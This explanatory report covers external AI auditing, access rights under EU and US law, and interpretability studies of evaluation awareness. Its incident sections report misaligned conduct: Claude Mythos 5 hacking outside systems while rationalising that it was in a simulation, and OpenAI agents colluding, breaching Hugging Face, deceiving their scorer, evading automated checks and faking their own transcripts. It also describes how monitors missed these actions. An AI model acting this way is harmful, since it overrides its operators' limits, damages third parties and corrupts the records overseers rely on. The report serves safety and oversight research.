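At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the deployed one. The comparison has to be statistical because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the audited model answers yes to a question 60 per cent of the time and the deployed model 50 per cent. With 200 answers from each, the expected difference of 10 percentage points is only about twice its standard error, so a single question gives weak evidence that the models differ. Using many questions helps, and log-probabilities help more, because one query to each model would give the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 directly.

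Even a close match shows only that the two systems behaved alike on those questions, at that time and for that account. A developer who recognised the auditor's account could send its requests to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. Auditors can make this harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts, but those provide the least information.

Hardware attestation, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-4, is a stronger check. The processor produces a signed record of the software and weights it has loaded, and the auditor compares this record with the one from the audit. They judge AAL-4 infeasible at present. In the meantime, they propose that auditors state which model version, safety settings and form of deployment each conclusion applies to, and that the conclusion lapse when any of these changes materially.

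### What the laws require

Voluntary arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill, so it matters what a law could compel.

| Text | Who gets access | What access the text names | Internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2026 implementing regulation | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, system state | Research and prototype models excluded before they reach the market |
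| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators | Activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as examples | Applies to models the Act covers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No mandatory independent auditor | None for an auditor | Developers' frameworks address internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Covered |
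| US FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Hired auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Covered |

The European Commission has the most explicit power to examine models. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out what it may request, including the weights, the source code and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would record what the examiners do.

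The regulation appears to allow full mechanistic analysis, since reading activations means inspecting the state of a running model and patching them means modifying it. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, must state its reasons and the fines for refusing. Academics and journalists get no access under this power unless the Commission appoints them.

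The Act applies less broadly to models that companies use only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it seems not to cover an unreleased research model. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that a company never releases but uses every day for ordinary work.

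The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and they may choose other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators must have as "adequate" and gives activations and gradients as examples.

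The Code's examples do not oblige a developer to provide each item. *Expanding External Access* reads the Code as setting black-box access with limited information as the minimum, and as treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper acknowledges that the Code's wording leaves room for disagreement. A signatory could therefore claim to comply without giving any evaluator access to the model's activations.

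American state laws mainly require documents and reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the framework duties in one federal proposal closely track those laws and include securing model weights and making decisions about internal use. California and New York have no equivalent of Illinois's mandatory independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out, so they create no auditor who could ask for a model's internals. California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that it did not apply when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

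The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further. From January 2028, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may insist that the review take place on its own premises and forbid note-taking or copying.

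The Illinois audit checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety framework, rather than examining the model. The audit clause does not mention weights or activations. An auditor could argue that checking a company's risk assessment requires testing the model, and the company could reply that its records are enough. The law covers models used only inside the company because its definition depends on training compute, not release. Large developers must manage the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. However, developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so the requirement does not apply to models that stay inside the company.

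Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among the sponsors of a federal alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require an annual audit much like Illinois's, but would give the auditor access to personnel and systems as well (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

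That verifier would report at least every six months, cover risks from internal use, and have to describe any material limits on its access. The duty to describe limits would be new and useful, because readers of current evaluations often cannot tell what access the evaluators were refused. The bill's term "systems" could well include a model's weights and activations, but the bill does not name either. An auditor would have to show that seeing them was reasonably necessary, and a reluctant developer could cite the mixed results of white-box tools in auditing experiments to argue that it was not.

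The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is aimed at.

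## How developers use interpretability on their own released models

A developer can run any internal analysis on the models it sells. Anthropic has published several of these analyses, and much of the work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use. Testers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but they need access to its activations to look for unstated suspicion.

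### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, often said during tests that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) quoted it telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic published a technical report with the model, called a system card, which devotes about 25 pages to white-box work. Researchers looked for changes in the model's internal representations during training, probed for evaluation awareness, and suppressed the representations of that awareness to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

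Anthropic used activation steering to suppress the model's representations of being tested. In its usual form, this replaces an activation h with h − αv, where v is the direction that represents "this is a test" and α sets the strength. According to Machine Herald (2026), the steered model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more in some scenarios. Transcripts alone could not have shown that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic concluded that test scenarios need to become more realistic as models improve.

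Intervening on the model gives better evidence than a probe would, but the result is still an uncertain guide to how the model behaves when it represents a situation as real. Features overlap in superposition, so a direction for "this is a test" may also partly encode "this is suspicious" or "this is harmful", and removing it could make a model less careful in general.

The card also covers logit diff amplification, a way to find rare behaviours that training has introduced. It compares a model's logits before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

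z = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Suppose training raises the log-odds of a harmful reply from −8 to −6. Its frequency rises from about one in 3,000 samples to one in 400, which a tester could easily miss. Adding three times that change (α = 3) brings the log-odds to −6 + 3 × 2 = 0, so the reply appears in half of samples. The method can show that training made the reply more likely, but not how often the unamplified model will give it. It needs an earlier checkpoint and full logits.

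### Test awareness in the Mythos models

For Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to identify causally important features, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It is easy to read too much into such labels, since Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes even among features for addition.

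A companion set of notes, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports internal signs of test awareness in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. Steering Mythos Preview to suppress this awareness made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it, so test awareness probably accounts for only part of its better results.

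The notes suggest treating the other 71 per cent of scenarios as a more reliable guide to behaviour. How much more reliable they are depends on how often the tools miss cases where the model recognised the test. If the tools caught only half of these cases, the model would have recognised the test in 58 per cent of all scenarios, including about 41 per cent of those the tools did not flag.

Steering sometimes had unexpected effects. The blogger akulakov reports that when researchers pushed Mythos Preview's activations towards positive emotions such as peacefulness, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions.

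By June 2026 the same kind of analysis covered training as well as tests. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the model was aware of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes in certain coding environments, but almost never said so. The summary puts the actively exploitative share at 6 per cent. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but not the code itself. These environments had a high risk of gaming the grader, so the rate across all of training could be much lower.

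The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November with the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked test awareness to one of the model's decisions. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

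cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures leave the prevalence of test awareness unclear and give little idea of how it changes the model's behaviour. Both objections seem right. Scores from 2 to 5 include cases where awareness was present but not connected to any action, so 43 per cent is not the total. And a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than suppressing the awareness and watching the choice change, which Anthropic had done for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments are a further reason for doubt, since the tools they tested rarely connected a behaviour to its cause.

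The rise is consistent with what the models wrote. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real settings.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated this awareness. More realistic tests may therefore not be the best remedy, though these findings may not hold for Claude.

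Anthropic also uses interpretability in its formal safety arguments, though in a supporting role. An Anthropic risk report from early 2026 claims that the company's model could not undermine the alignment assessment. It cites six kinds of evidence for this claim, including "exploratory" interpretability, sabotage tests and checks on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

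### What Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations suggested

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice target to retrieve a secret. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

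In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

In July Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment published in September. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's words. The new evidence on Mythos 5 came partly from behavioural experiments and partly from the model's activations.

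| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of outputs likely to come from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so for about 1% of actions |
| Edited the transcript to look more real, just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45% |
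| Looked for words such as "probably" in the activations while the model called its environment simulated | Present at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Had a natural language autoencoder describe the activations behind 234 actions that mentioned a simulation | 44 descriptions (19%) indicated that something was real |
| Did the same for 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated | 103 (4%) repeatedly described the model as rationalising |

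The first two rows require only running the model and editing its input, and they have by far the largest effects. Together they are good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet and mostly continued anyway, though it usually stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

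The internal readings bear on the narrower question of whether the model had doubts it did not express. The third row comes from the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a body of text. The difference is 3.4 percentage points. The comparison has a control, but a slight excess of "perhaps" could reflect many things besides doubt about the simulation.

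The fourth row has no comparison rate, so it is hard to know whether 19 per cent is high. The descriptions are also ambiguous. When the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the autoencoder's description was that a real Stripe page had loaded. That could be a belief the model withheld, an accurate description of a real page, or an inference the autoencoder added.

Anthropic raises a similar problem with the last row. "Building a justification for continuing" also describes what a model writes when it argues for carrying on, so the autoencoder may only be describing the text. The company says the internal evidence is inconclusive by itself but weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. One of the main hopes for interpretability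 was that it would settle cases where a model's own account is in doubt, but it did not settle this one, even though the developer had complete access.

The second incident involved an unreleased research model that spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. The autoencoder showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, internal analysis of the model's reasoning found no evidence that it was withholding doubts.

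Researchers then asked the model whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210, about 5 per cent, showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but Anthropic did not say how many such answers there were. If they were the remaining 15 of the 225, a 5 per cent rate would produce no signs about half the time by chance.

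Anthropic reports no internal readings for the other two incidents. They were hardly needed for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote openly that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the share of runs that touched the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator brought it to zero. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, came to light later and has had only a preliminary assessment.

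Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's internals before release, but says its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment of this severity. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. Activations exist only for inputs that someone runs, so tools that analyse them have the same gaps as the test scenarios. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes a more cautious risk rating to the uncertainty these incidents created.

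### Probes and monitors in service

An incident assessment can take weeks, but a classifier has to work while the model is running. Anthropic's released models have cyber classifiers that block hacking requests. These were off during the exercises, so Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through them and through two monitors that read text. The cyber classifiers scored only the models' actions. Anthropic calls the results "probe classifier scores", and the word "probe" suggests that these classifiers read activations.

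| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (probe scores) | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's check on each proposed action | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Offline monitor that reads the transcript | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack |

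The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they detect hacking, not misalignment, and they flagged many turns before any model had reached the internet, when the models were still doing the exercise as intended. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much that the tests could not run.

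The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions. This supports using monitors that don't depend on what a model writes about itself. Reading activations doesn't guarantee that independence, because a model's written reasoning also affects its later activations.

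Classifiers hinder ordinary users when they block harmless work. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 40 per cent for biology. Blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. However, fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and telling which would require knowing how many of the blocked requests were harmless and how many harmful ones got through.

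### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's experiment on DiffusionGemma, described earlier, is another case of a developer intervening on its own model. Its result is firmer than Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5, mainly because it is easier to test whether performance depends on some information than whether a model believes what it writes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma models, according to Machine Herald.

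OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, was about how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning. That is a different question from the one in Anthropic's suppression experiments, because a monitor can follow written reasoning closely and still miss awareness that the model never writes down.

### Who can check the developer's findings

Developers decide which internal analyses to run and which to publish, so their unfavourable findings deserve more trust than their reassuring ones. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that test awareness had risen to 43 per cent, or that its July account was wrong. A claim that internal analysis found nothing worrying would need more support, because readers could not know which tools the company had tried or how many transcripts it had examined.

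Outsiders can check some of the incident work. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the reasoning or show the tool outputs to another model. But outsiders cannot repeat the template lens or autoencoder readings without Mythos 5's activations. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but this does not mean they reran the developer's internal analyses.

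METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The terms Anthropic announced are broad but do not mention weights or activations. If METR gets neither, it can review how Anthropic reached its conclusions about the internal state of Mythos 5 but cannot repeat the measurements.

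## An outside investigation under restricted access: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and roughly 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

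OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records. Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation, although ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. The terms of access are unusually well documented because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes them along with its findings.

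### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Period in scope | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards |
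| Records | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts with raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access; they had to request data |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

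Wijk and colleagues do not list weights or activations among their data and tools, and all the analyses they describe use text. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

The usual access labels don't fit this arrangement well. The investigators could not send questions to the model most involved, as customers of a closed model can, but they could read its raw reasoning, which customers rarely see. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted weights, someone could still recompute many of the activations from the saved transcripts.

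### How much of the activity the records covered

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the full contents of the message board late on the last day. After a second visit, the investigators suspected that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that they had seen roughly 30 per cent.

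For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete this enlarged set was, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, identified a likely author for another six, and failed on one. They concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of the activity, since many have gaps or end early. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5 per cent, so "well over" may be a slight overstatement, but the set was clearly close to complete.

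A report written under the original two-day terms would have missed two findings from the extra visits. Cotra told reporters that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also discovered during the third visit that agents had tampered with some of their own transcripts.

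### What the transcripts could establish

| Agreed question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To solve benchmark tasks by one specified method; other agents later sent them requests |
| What did they do, and when? | A detailed timeline, with most times estimated |
| What was their reasoning? | Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them |
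| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, but rarely from people as far as the scans could tell |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, through more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because an estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to exploit as instructed |

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described it as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer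 and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Server records show only an intruder's actions, so Hugging Face could not have learned from its own systems what the intruder hoped to find.

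The answers about reasoning and concealment depend heavily on what the agents wrote. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no attempts to disguise their reasoning. This is some evidence that the text was candid, but a model can have a motive it never writes down. The scarcity of written plans to deceive people is therefore weaker evidence than the many written plans to deceive the scorer.

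Agents could also tamper with the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that agents had faked. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. Agents also gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, and the company did not copy the message board until 20 July. Access to the weights would not have solved this problem, because running a model on an altered transcript produces activations for the altered text.

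### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which three people could only spot-check. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI, but they also list this reliance on AI among its main limitations.

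Some of the errors were basic. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed the faked tool outputs. A later scan specifically for tampering found them but missed at least one known case.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too alarming. Wijk described the AI analysis to reporters as "very credulous".

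Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have provided a useful second analysis without sending confidential data elsewhere.

### Causes in training

The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

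One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not test this explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on misalignment in training and evaluation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the causes in training.

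METR had set out what a root-cause investigation needs before this one began. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or use the environments in which the incidents happened
- interview staff
- run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training

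Ideally, investigators would also have ablation experiments, in which someone removes part of the training data and measures how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators had the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts of the main week. They could run only the model that played the smaller part, and they had no access to the training data.

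This list doesn't include reading activations. Running the research model would probably have helped more, judging by Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, where the clearest results came from editing a transcript and rerunning the model. An ablation of the collaboration training would have tested the researcher's suggestion more directly, but only OpenAI could have done this.

### Forensic questions at each level of access

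Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can reach. Their white-box category includes training data as well as weights.

| Question | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Whatever was visible from outside | A reconstruction from logs, prompts and tool records, if someone kept them | The same, plus any internal state captured at the time |
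| Did something in its input cause it? | Behavioural tests, often on a stand-in model | Tracing the input's path and replaying it on the parts within reach | The same, with tests on the model itself |
| Did training cause it? | No independent answer | Only indirectly, by ruling out other causes | Tracing behaviour to training examples, comparing weights, probing activations |
| Confidence in their worked example | Low | Medium | High |

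The worked example uses the hypothetical financial assistant described earlier. The firm that deployed it shows that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, while the regulator can show only a pattern of harm.

These confidence ratings come from a hypothetical case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their framework a first scaffold rather than a validated standard. They also say that white-box techniques provide forensic indicators, which don't automatically prove a cause. The "high" rating therefore depends on how well those techniques work on the model being investigated, and the auditing experiments give reason for caution.

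In the real incident, Hugging Face had roughly black-box access, the investigators had close to grey-box access, and only OpenAI had the weights and training data. The investigators answered the first question in detail. On the second, they found good evidence that impossible tasks and messages from other agents had contributed, but they could not remove either factor and rerun the research model. They could not pursue the third. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a general problem in which the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for its victims to obtain.

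The investigation shows that outsiders can reconstruct a very complicated incident from transcripts, and that a company's first selection of records can leave out most of what happened, even when its staff cooperate. No outside team studied the same incident with fuller access, so it is unclear how much the weights or training data would have added.

### Whether the investigation was independent

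Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, invited them back twice and gave them most of the additional data they requested. An OpenAI spokesperson also called the collaboration an important precedent.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less satisfied, although Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which was out of scope, mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual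 property to protect. Other critics said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

The critics have the better case on independence, though the redactions themselves seem to have done limited damage. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

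METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report under similar terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, which could help answer the questions about causes that Wijk and colleagues had to set aside. The first evaluator it named is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly,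 and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.
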